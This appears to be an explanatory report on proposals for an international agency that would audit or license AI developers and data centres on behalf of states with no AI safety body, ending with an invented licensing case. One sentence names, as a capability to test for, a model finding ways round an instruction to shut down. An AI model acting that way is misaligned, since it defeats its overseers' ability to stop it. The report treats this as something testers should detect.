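# An international agency as fallback AI auditor and licensor for countries without a national AI safety body

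## Licences, audits and the countries with no body to issue them

One of the narrower proposals for an international artificial intelligence (AI) agency would have it audit, and perhaps license, AI developers and data centres for any state that has no experts of its own and asks for the service. The agency would do the technical work, while the state's own officials and courts would keep the power to fine a company or shut down a data centre.

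The proposal starts from the fact that companies in the United States and China make most of the strongest general-purpose AI models, while people nearly everywhere use them. These models can write, program and answer questions across many fields instead of doing one fixed task. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of twenty jurisdictions outside those two countries and describes each as having to govern models made elsewhere by companies it can neither license nor tax. The twenty, which include the European Union (EU), are fairly influential, and most countries have fewer means of governing these models.

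The host state is the country with legal authority over a given company, data centre or deployment. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Lawmakers often identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26. A national AI safety body is a public institute or regulator whose staff can evaluate advanced AI systems, whether or not it has legal powers.

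### An audit and the nearest thing to a licence

An audit is an independent check of a model, company or data centre against stated requirements. Illinois has the clearest current example. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed by the governor on 6 July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent third party to check whether they comply with the act. The audits must be annual, and developers must publish the auditor's report in redacted form, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. No other US state had gone that far, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. The act's audit requirement begins only on 1 January 2028, so no developer has yet had to undergo an audit under it.

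A licence is revocable legal permission that a company must obtain before it trains, hosts or deploys a covered AI system. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued in 2023 for licensing the most powerful models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the political mood then turned, with the strictest American state bills failing and milder ones that mirror what companies already do becoming law. None of the laws in either comparison requires a developer to get a licence before training a frontier model.

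The closest working example is in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own data protection law. Schwab and colleagues found two 2023 rules there that forbid commercial deployment of AI systems unless the deployer meets set conditions. A 2026 framework adds outside certifiers accredited by the zone's data protection commissioner. In effect, a company needs a certificate, much like a deployment licence, before it can run a covered system commercially in the zone. The requirement doesn't cover training, and it applies only within a financial district.

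The EU has a related check, run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The office assesses whether some systems built on such models comply with the law before they go on sale. The assessment covers the finished product but not the underlying model. China, which neither comparison covers, also requires checks before release. Under rules from 2023, providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. These requirements also don't apply to training, only to offering a service to the public.

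### Testing, inspecting, permitting, certifying

People who call for "oversight" of AI may have any of four activities in mind, and these need different staff and yield different results.

Testing a model means measuring what it can do, such as whether it gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon or finds ways round an instruction to shut down. Testers need access to the model, computing power and specialists, and they produce evidence. The law seldom requires such testing. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation or verification across sixteen jurisdictions. Six were binding law, and two of those applied to the company that built the model. One is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them but lets them do the work in-house. The other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act. In their summary,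 however, Schwab and colleagues treat the EU as the only place with a binding duty of this kind, so the Korean provision is probably weaker.

An EU code of practice that fills in the details of Article 55 calls for outside evaluators, but signing it is voluntary. CSIS notes that developers who sign may still skip outside evaluation if their model is similar to one already considered safe or if they cannot find suitable experts.

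In the United States and Britain, government testing rests on agreements with the companies. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for access to models before release, and the government's testing centre has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the British arrangement a failing mark on one count because access depends on the laboratories' cooperation, not a legal obligation. Events that autumn supported the criticism. In September the UK AI Security Institute wrote that, by Anthropic's own account, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. By October the institute was testing the latest generation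 again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But the minister conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be realistic about how permanent such access is. If Britain can lose access, a country with no institute and no agreement has little reason to expect it.

Inspecting a company or a data centre is closer to accountancy. Inspectors look at how an organisation behaves: whether it follows its published safety plan, reports incidents, and guards the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let anyone who copied them run the model. At a data centre they would also ask who is using the chips and for what. The Illinois audits will be inspections of companies. The CSIS comparison includes one serious attempt at oversight of data centres, California's S.B. 1047, which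 would have required operators of computing clusters to vet their customers. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, and EU legislators never considered a similar duty.

Granting a licence is a legal act. Officials may draw on tests and inspections, but they must also decide how much risk the country will accept, which tests can't determine. A government can have the power to forbid without requiring companies to seek permission first, as with two US measures, one of them still a bill. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to block people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

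Jurisdictional certification is a finding that a government's own system of AI supervision meets agreed international standards. It does not show whether any particular company in that state is careful or reckless. Some proposals add conditional market access, under which countries would allow trade in AI products or chips only with certified states. Nothing of the sort appears in the laws that Schwab and colleagues or CSIS compared. The closest published example is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, a China-based forum. The report rates 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness, but warns readers not to take the result as a judgment or ranking of any country.

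### Which countries have a body, and what it may do

The best-known national bodies belong to a network that governments set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members compare methods and have run joint tests, and in July 2026 they completed their first guidance document for outside evaluators. Their published work does not include testing models for non-members.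 *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) also objects that only Kenya and Singapore come from the global South, and that the institutes' mandates cover the dangers of frontier models but not systems already in use.

Membership of the network is a poor guide to legal power. Sorted by whether they have a body that evaluates AI, and whether that body can enforce anything, the jurisdictions fall out like this:

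| Position in the second half of 2026 | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Evaluation body with power to enforce | European Union |
| Evaluation body without that power | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
| AI authority with power to enforce, but no evaluation body on record | United Arab Emirates |
| Evaluation body announced | Malaysia |
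| No evaluation body on record | Brazil, Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Taiwan |

All the entries except the American and Malaysian ones come from Schwab and colleagues, whose data run to 30 July 2026. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they cover have an evaluation body. Of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings, including by imposing fines. The United Arab Emirates has no testing institute, but its federal AI authority, created in June 2026, can enforce rules. Kenya belongs to the international network, but its planned AI commissioner exists only in a bill.

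Some of the bodies in the row without enforcement power are weaker than their listing suggests. Schwab and colleagues recorded powers on paper and did not check whether a body had the staff or money to use them. Germany's National Security Council decided to create its institute only in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November. Malaysia announced its institute in July while its ministry was still working on an AI governance bill, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. China is outside the network but has at least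 one similar institute, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose staff helped write the World Internet Conference report.

About forty of the 193 members of the United Nations (UN) have a public body that evaluates advanced AI, or the beginnings of one, and roughly 150 have none. This is a generous count, which includes all 27 EU members because of the AI Office and adds China, Kenya and Malaysia. It is also rough, because neither survey searched every country. Regional bodies could reduce the number of countries with no such body. For example, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a single institute for all of Africa that would build on Kenya's place in the network.

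### The 118 countries

The usual proxy for this gap is the number of countries outside international AI initiatives. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. The seven were the 2019 AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and of the G20; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention; a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI; a 2023 statement by G7 ministers; and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 118 included 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in Eastern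 Europe, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

The count of 118 measures whether countries take part in international declarations, not whether they can examine a model. South Africa is not among the 118 because it belongs to the G20, yet Schwab and colleagues searched its statutes, guidance and strategies and found no provision on general-purpose AI. The only candidate was a draft national AI policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026. The Advisory Body also left the UN's own texts out of its sample, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, so being among the 118 does not mean a country has never endorsed an international text on AI.

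Participation has widened since 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which both grew out of the Advisory Body's recommendations. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) presented them as the start of a more inclusive system. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the dialogue has held its first meeting, in Geneva. Also in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI. Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council of Europe's AI committee as observers in 2025, after its convention had opened for signature. If the 2024 count were repeated with these bodies included, it would fall below 118, but no additional country would be able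 to test a model. The scientific panel reviews evidence and the dialogue is a forum for discussion, and neither examines companies.

### Three kinds of country without a body

Some countries without an evaluation body host large data centres. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites a study that found data centres capable of training or running AI in only 33 countries, including South Africa. Officials in a host country could enter the buildings that house the chips or cut off their power, even if the developer is on another continent. According to Transformer, a senior White House official said in July 2026 that the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 had trained the model on advanced American chips that were either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. If the chips were in Thailand, the developer was under a different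 government from the machines it used. For countries in Thailand's position, a licence to host or train would cover equipment that their officials could physically control.

A larger number of countries only use AI. The developer, the chips and the weights are all abroad, so the state can control only whether and on what terms companies offer the product to its residents. Any licence it issued could cover only deployment. Peru prohibits certain uses but has no provision on evaluating a model. Chile and Nigeria have bills that would require evaluation, but neither has passed. Tests from elsewhere may also miss what matters locally, because developers and auditors work mostly in English and from Western lists of concerns. Dias gives the example of India, where evaluators had to rework a standard bias test because it left out caste. India now has an institute that could do such work, but most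 countries that only use AI have none.

There is little evidence about countries whose state institutions barely function. Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions for their influence in the field, and the World Internet Conference's sample of 24 included only three lower-middle- or low-income countries. Dias names Myanmar, Syria, Sudan and Ethiopia as places where AI-enabled hate speech and disinformation have fuelled persecution, violence and armed conflict, though the four governments differ considerably in how much they control. An agency that works on request needs a government that can make the request and officials who can carry out the agency's decision. If two rival authorities each claim to be the government, it is unclear whose request would count, and refusing a licence would have little effect if nobody could make the company comply.

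The agency would offer these countries fallback provision, which means doing a regulator's technical work only where the host state cannot do it and has asked for it. Any authority the agency had would come from delegation, a state's grant of part of its powers to an outside body by treaty, agreement or statute. Regulators already have a looser arrangement called reliance, in which one regulator bases its own decision on another's assessment and remains responsible for that decision. Fallback provision for AI is a proposal, and as of the end of 2026 no institution offers it.

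## The case for an agency that audits companies at a state's request

The main argument for such an agency takes up about two pages of a larger proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It calls on states to found an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify governments' oversight of AI and deal with individual companies only where a government wanted it to. The paper's twelve authors came from universities, policy institutes and Microsoft. They modeled the IAIO on the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The aviation agency, ICAO, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and leaves the supervision itself to them.

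The IAIO would draw up minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had written them into law and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set, under which every certified country would require three licences. The first would cover any project to train or deploy a model above roughly 10^24 FLOP. The second would cover any company that trains models with more than a set amount of computing, and the third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centre operators would have to account for their chips, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models. Trager and colleagues offer the FLOP threshold only as an example and expect regulators to revise it. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, so today it would cover many models well short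 of the frontier.

National regulators would issue all three licences, but most countries have no regulator able to do so. Trager and colleagues expected the United States and China to build capable regulators, but thought this infeasible for smaller or less developed states. They therefore proposed that the IAIO also monitor companies directly "at the behest of the state which holds jurisdiction over those firms".

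Under this service, IAIO staff would examine a company and certify whether it met the standards, and the host state would impose any penalties. To be in full compliance itself, the state would also have to show that bad findings led to prompt action. If the state later wanted its own regulator, the IAIO would lend experts to help set one up. Trager and colleagues describe the service as monitoring and certifying companies, but don't mention licensing them. Presumably the state would issue licences based on the IAIO's findings. An agency that granted licences in a state's name would go beyond their proposal.

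### Why a state might hand over the work

A country might have one large data centre, which rents its chips to foreign developers. To earn certification without outside help, the government would have to compete with AI companies to recruit people who could trace chip purchases, test the building's defences against skilled attackers, and recognise a frontier training run from usage records, all for one site. Trager and colleagues argue that the IAIO would spare the country this initial cost and the cost of retraining staff each time the standards changed to keep up with the technology.

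Trager and colleagues also expect economies of scale, though they give no figures. An inspectorate that served forty such countries could develop its methods once, and its staff would see enough data centres to become good at the job. The savings would probably vary with the kind of work. A model that gives real help towards a biological weapon does so in every country, so a single test could serve every state that asked. Inspectors can share methods and training, but somebody still has to visit each site. Savings would be smallest on checks for local harms, such as caste bias in India.

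Trager and colleagues also cite cybersecurity as a reason to delegate the work. A regulator that examines AI companies collects information that rivals and criminals would like to steal, and some governments can't protect it as well as an international organisation could. But storing many countries' information together makes it a more attractive target, and they concede that IAIO staff might learn or leak technical secrets such as algorithms and training methods. Their main safeguard is that countries with leading AI companies would keep their own regulators, so the IAIO would seldom look inside those companies. They would also adopt precautions from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which restricts foreign intelligence material to a few staff under non-disclosure agreements. They expect such measures to reduce the problem but not fully solve it.

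The safeguard works best if the countries that use the service have only minor AI companies. It is weaker where a leading foreign developer rents a data centre in one of those countries, because inspecting the data centre could expose the developer's work. The developer's home government would probably want a say before international inspectors went in.

Delegation could also be quicker. A country could use the IAIO's inspectors while it trained its own, and so enter the certified market sooner.

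The remaining argument is about trust. If the same organisation applied the same standards everywhere, companies would gain less by moving to a country with lax inspectors, and governments could be surer that their competitors' companies faced real checks. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of a lift company, which tenants would trust more than an inspection by the building's owner. They add that the IAIO might be able to certify countries more cheaply if they used its monitoring, although it would then be certifying its own work.

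The service also answers the objection that certification alone would tend to exclude countries because they are poor. A country with no regulator would fail the IAIO's assessment even if every company on its territory were careful, because nobody there could show that they were. With the service, the IAIO could hold all countries to one standard and still offer the poorer ones a realistic way to meet it. This seems the best reason to include the service, and it doesn't depend on how much money pooling would save.

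The precedents that Trager and colleagues cite support certifying governments more than auditing companies on their behalf. They report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved enormously over those 75 years. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues note that the FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to measure. In both cases the international body assessed governments, which did their own inspecting. ICAO does help states that fall short, which is a precedent for training a regulator but only a partial one for doing its work. After ICAO's 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train local staff, and other countries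 donated courses.

### Trade as the reason to ask

Few governments would invite foreign inspectors just to save money on a regulator they hadn't planned to build. Trager and colleagues rely on conditional market access to motivate governments.

Certified countries would ban the import or sale of AI products if any part of the supply chain ran through an uncertified country. A developer that trained a model in an uncertified data centre could not sell it in those markets, so it would have good reason to rent chips elsewhere. Certified countries could also refuse to export advanced chips and models to uncertified ones. A government that wanted to keep its data centre in business would need a certificate, and the quickest way to get one might be to ask the IAIO to do the monitoring.

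The IAIO could go further and require each country to write these bans into its own law before it received a certificate. Punishing a country that breaks an international agreement normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. Under this rule, the bans would apply automatically, and governments would have to make an effort to lift them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter agreement would be harder to launch, and that if one of the few very large markets left, others might follow until little of the agreement remained.

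Aviation again provides the model. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet ICAO's standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. Chinese law recognises foreign flight crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements match ICAO's minimum. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties tied to trade were much more likely than other treaties to have their intended effects. They believe that world trade rules would allow such bans on safety grounds, as long as the bans weren't disguised protection for domestic industries. But software is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, and they accept that export controls would have to develop further to handle it.

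The strength of this incentive would depend on what a country has to lose. A country that hosts large data centres could lose both customers and chips. A country that only uses AI sells few AI products abroad and buys few advanced chips, so it would have little reason to ask for the service, and the IAIO would have little to inspect there. Such a country would still benefit, because it could refuse products from uncertified countries without testing anything itself. Where state institutions barely function, the service might not lead to a certificate, because the government could not act on the findings. The service therefore best suits countries that host large data centres, which are a minority of those with no evaluation body.

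Trager and colleagues mention a tougher option, in which some countries would have to accept monitoring of their companies as a condition of trade. They warn that this would be controversial and might make certification less attractive. It would also be harder to claim that the state had requested the monitoring. Even with the milder version, it is unclear how voluntary a request made under market pressure can be.

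No country in the CSIS comparison requires a licence before training, although Trager and colleagues expected in 2023 that the leading AI countries would soon regulate through licences or something close to them. They expected the IAIO to then bring the national systems into line. An IAIO founded now would have no such systems to certify, and would first have to persuade the leading countries to create them.

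### What other designs offer a state with no regulator

Other proposals for international oversight fill the same gap in different ways. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards and help countries apply them. Three people worked on both this paper and the IAIO proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would have a network of national AI safety institutes test models. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published on the website If Anyone Builds It, would create an International Superintelligence Agency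 to verify limits on AI training, chips and research. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

| Proposal | Who would examine companies | What would happen to a state with no regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | National regulators, or the IAIO on request | The IAIO would do the technical work and the state would enforce |
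| Ho and colleagues | National regulators, and possibly the organisation | It would get help to set up a regulator |
| Belfield | National regulators and the agency | It could not import advanced chips in quantity until the agency had certified its regulation |
| Scholefield and colleagues | National institutes, with accredited private auditors for security and management | The treaty provisions don't say, though the accompanying review mentions regional institutes |
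| MIRI draft | The agency | The article that founds the agency doesn't say, but allows voluntary funding for training and other support |

Ho and colleagues would have the organisation help a country establish and maintain its own regulation. Common standards would save a new regulator from working out which rules it needed. When they describe the organisation, they don't say who would examine companies until that regulator was ready. They list international licensing among the tasks that an international body might perform to monitor compliance, but they treat monitoring as a possibility and don't connect licensing with countries that have no regulator.

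Belfield's scheme puts more pressure on such countries. Only a handful of places make the most advanced chips and the equipment behind them, and each generation soon goes out of date, so a country outside the agreement could not get round the ban by stockpiling. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that lack effective regulation and might resent the ban. The Emirates now has an AI authority but no evaluation body on record, so it might still fall short. Belfield's agency would also spread skills and computing infrastructure, and might eventually send its own inspectors into data centres. Belfield presents those inspections as a way to reassure other countries rather than as a replacement for a missing regulator.

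A chip agreement of this kind would fit well with the IAIO's service, because a country cut off from chips could ask the IAIO for monitoring instead of having to build its own agency first. Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or decades to set up, and points out that the IAEA agreed on its model for inspections about thirteen years after its founding.

The network that Scholefield and colleagues prefer would use existing institutes, but it would reproduce their uneven distribution across countries. The deepest tests need extensive access to a model and staff with security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other countries would have to accept its results. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion by Ziosi and others that regional institutes support countries with none of their own. The single African institute that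 some researchers want would be one example. The treaty provisions that Scholefield and colleagues recommend don't include regional institutes.

Their review also includes a 2024 warning from the UK's institute that evaluations could not yet provide confident assurance that a system was safe. An IAIO certificate, like any other, could therefore show that a company had met the agreed requirements, but not that its model was harmless. A government with no experts of its own would be the most likely to confuse the two.

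Under the MIRI draft, the lack of a national regulator would matter less, because international staff would do the verifying. A country would consent by joining. After that, a majority of a fifteen-member council could approve a challenge inspection, so the host state would not decide alone. Five of the seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The draft also addresses outdated standards, which Ho and colleagues consider one of the main difficulties for an international body. In an emergency, the agency's head could change a computing threshold at once, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This is fast, but it gives one official far more power than the IAIO's service would need.

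### Support in 2026

International oversight of AI gained prominent supporters in the autumn of 2026, but none of them proposed that an international body license companies on a state's behalf.

On 21 September, the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version on the Finnish president's website lists 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and to ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", and it asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when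 AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The request for trusted evaluation is most relevant to countries without their own AI safety body. An IAIO could provide that evaluation, but so could a regional institute, or another country's institute that shared its results. The signatories don't choose among these options. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. That comparison suggests inspections under an international agreement more than audits at a state's request. The call also has no legal force. It creates no agency or testing regime and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

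The signatories include the presidents of Kenya and South Africa and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, whose countries have no evaluation body on record. Their signatures show that some governments without such a body want access to evaluation, but not that they would let an international agency audit companies on their territory.

The countries with the most power over trade in AI were mostly absent. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). According to Belfield, companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea carry out the critical steps in making advanced chips. Of those five countries, only the Netherlands was on the list at the launch. Conditional market access would have little force without the others.

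The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the September call and made his own on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He asked member states to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested that countries might start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. By the end of the summit he was asking states only to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He leaves office at the end of December, so any framework will depend on his successor and the member states.

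Guterres favoured strengthening the capacity of countries without experts to test AI in local conditions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He also pointed to a UN-supported network of 27 training and research centres in five regions, and said he had proposed a global fund for such work. This support is close to what Ho and colleagues describe. An international agency that did the testing itself would be a different policy, although a country could use one while its own staff were learning.

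Accascina's proposal, also from 2026, is for a small UN evaluation unit, and it too stops short of licensing on a state's behalf.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, came closer to conditional market access. In a video message to the Barbados summit, he argued that access to markets should depend on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, dpa-AFX reported. A company or government could meet that condition by signing. Under the IAIO, a country would also have to show that somebody was checking its companies, so a country with no regulator would have a reason to ask for help.

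## How one licence application would be handled, step by step

In this invented case, a small state with no national AI safety body hosts a data centre owned by a foreign company, the operator. The data centre holds 20,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train AI models. A second foreign company, the developer, wants to rent all of them for 90 days to train a general-purpose model, and the government has asked the agency for help. Trager and colleagues describe such a service only in outline, so the terms of the statute and the agreement are also invented, although the parties could copy many of those terms from existing laws.

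### How large the training run would be

Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. In practice the developer gets about 40% of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

20,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

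That is six times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which still stood in July 2026 according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. It is about 60% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold that California, New York and Illinois use, according to Skadden. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). At this pace, the developer would pass Trager and colleagues' example threshold of 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half and the EU's on day 15. It would need until day 145 to reach the states' threshold.

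The model would cross the American threshold as well after 90 days of training if utilisation were 65% or the chips were twice as fast. New York also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and so does Illinois. Another 55 days of such training on the same chips would take the total past 10^26.

Developers that cross these thresholds must report and manage risks. Illinois comes closest to requiring a licence. DLA Piper reports that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The invented state would go further and require a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP on its territory.

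### The statute and the agreement

The government would need a statute before it asked the agency for anything beyond advice. The statute would forbid unlicensed training above the threshold and name a ministry to issue licences. It would let the agency's inspectors enter the data centre with a ministry official, and let the ministry impose fines, suspend licences and cut off the electricity. A letter from the ministry would be quicker, but a court might later find that the inspectors had no right to enter.

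The agreement between the ministry and the agency would then list each delegated task, and anything not on the list would stay with the ministry. The two sides could model their rules on inspectors' independence on the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which covers outside experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI developer, and whether the two have had contracts over at least the previous 12 months. It can dismiss an expert who loses that independence or fails to protect secrets. The ministry should want the same right to dismiss individual inspectors, because it would lose its only source of expertise if it dismissed the whole agency.

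One possible division of the work is as follows. The agency's liability would depend on how much immunity it had from national courts.

| Step | Who acts | Who is liable for failures | What happens if someone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and statute | Parliament and ministry | Host state | Without a statute, the agency can only advise. If the agency declines, the ministry must find other experts or refuse the project |
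| Agreement | Ministry and agency | Each side, for its own promises | Inspections can't begin |
| Filing | Developer | Developer, for false or missing information | The operator may not rent it the chips |
| Data centre checks | Agency, with a ministry official | Operator, for false records; agency, for leaks | The ministry suspends the operator's licence |
| Model evaluation | Agency | Developer, for obstructing the tests; agency, for leaks or careless work | The agency reports that it can't reach a finding, and the ministry refuses the licence |
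| Audit report | Agency | Agency | The ministry extends the deadline or hires other testers |
| Licence decision | Ministry or agency, depending on the degree of delegation | Usually the host state | The statute's default applies |
| Monitoring | Operator and agency | Operator, for meters and logs | Training stops until readings resume |
| Incident report | Developer | Developer | The ministry fines the developer and may suspend the licence |
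| Suspension | Ministry | Host state, if the order was unlawful | Officials cut the power |
| Appeal | Developer and national court | Host state, if it loses | If the agency withholds its evidence, the ministry may lose |
| Renewal or handover | Ministry and agency | Host state, for the tasks it takes over | The licence lapses, or the agency leaves after a notice period |

### The filing and the data centre

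The developer would file its application before training began. Trager and colleagues propose that the application describe the training procedure, the data and the hardware. The ministry would also ask for the planned compute in FLOP, the planned dates, the names of everyone who would hold the weights, and the test results that would make the developer stop.

The data centre operator would make the first check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines a system in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and data centre operators confirm the notification before giving them access to the chips. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics. In the invented case, an operator that skipped the check would risk its own licence.

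Inspectors would then visit the building. They would count the chips and compare the number with purchase records, test the defences against theft, and read the customer records. The chip count would set an upper limit on the computation, since 20,000 of these chips running at full speed for 90 days could perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is above the American threshold, so the inspectors would also need to know how close to full speed the chips were running.

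Inspectors could learn some of this remotely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters that detect tampering and monitors that record the traffic between chips. Readings from these devices would let the agency estimate how busy the chips were and notice if they kept working after the run should have ended. The readings wouldn't show whether the chips were training the licensed model, training a second one, or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need the operator's logs of who ran what, ideally with cryptographic protection so that the operator couldn't rewrite them undetected.

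Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, lets parties check more while revealing less. Two parties agree on a piece of code, each adds a private input, such as the developer's model or the agency's test questions, and both see only the result. The board warns that the method is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount. Future chips might be able to prove almost any fact about a computation, but expert estimates of what it would take to build mechanisms that rival states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. For an application filed now, the agency would have to rely mainly on visits, meters and logs.

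These methods would also miss any training done elsewhere. Trager and colleagues point out that a developer could split a run between operators so that each part stayed below the threshold. The agency might notice if both operators were in countries that used its service, which is an advantage over a single ministry. If one operator was in a country outside the scheme, the agency would probably know no more than the ministry did.

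### What testers need to see

The model in the application doesn't exist yet, so before the ministry decides whether training may start, the agency can only test the developer's previous model and examine the safety plan for the new one. During training, the agency would test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. It would then test the finished model before the weights left the training site. The ministry would therefore decide twice, first on training and then on release.

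How much the tests reveal depends on the testers' access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels:

| Level | What testers can do with the model | Examples of the records they see | Where it might be suitable |
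|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Topics in the training data, a list of safeguards, brief statements about the company's own tests | A minor update or a low-risk model |
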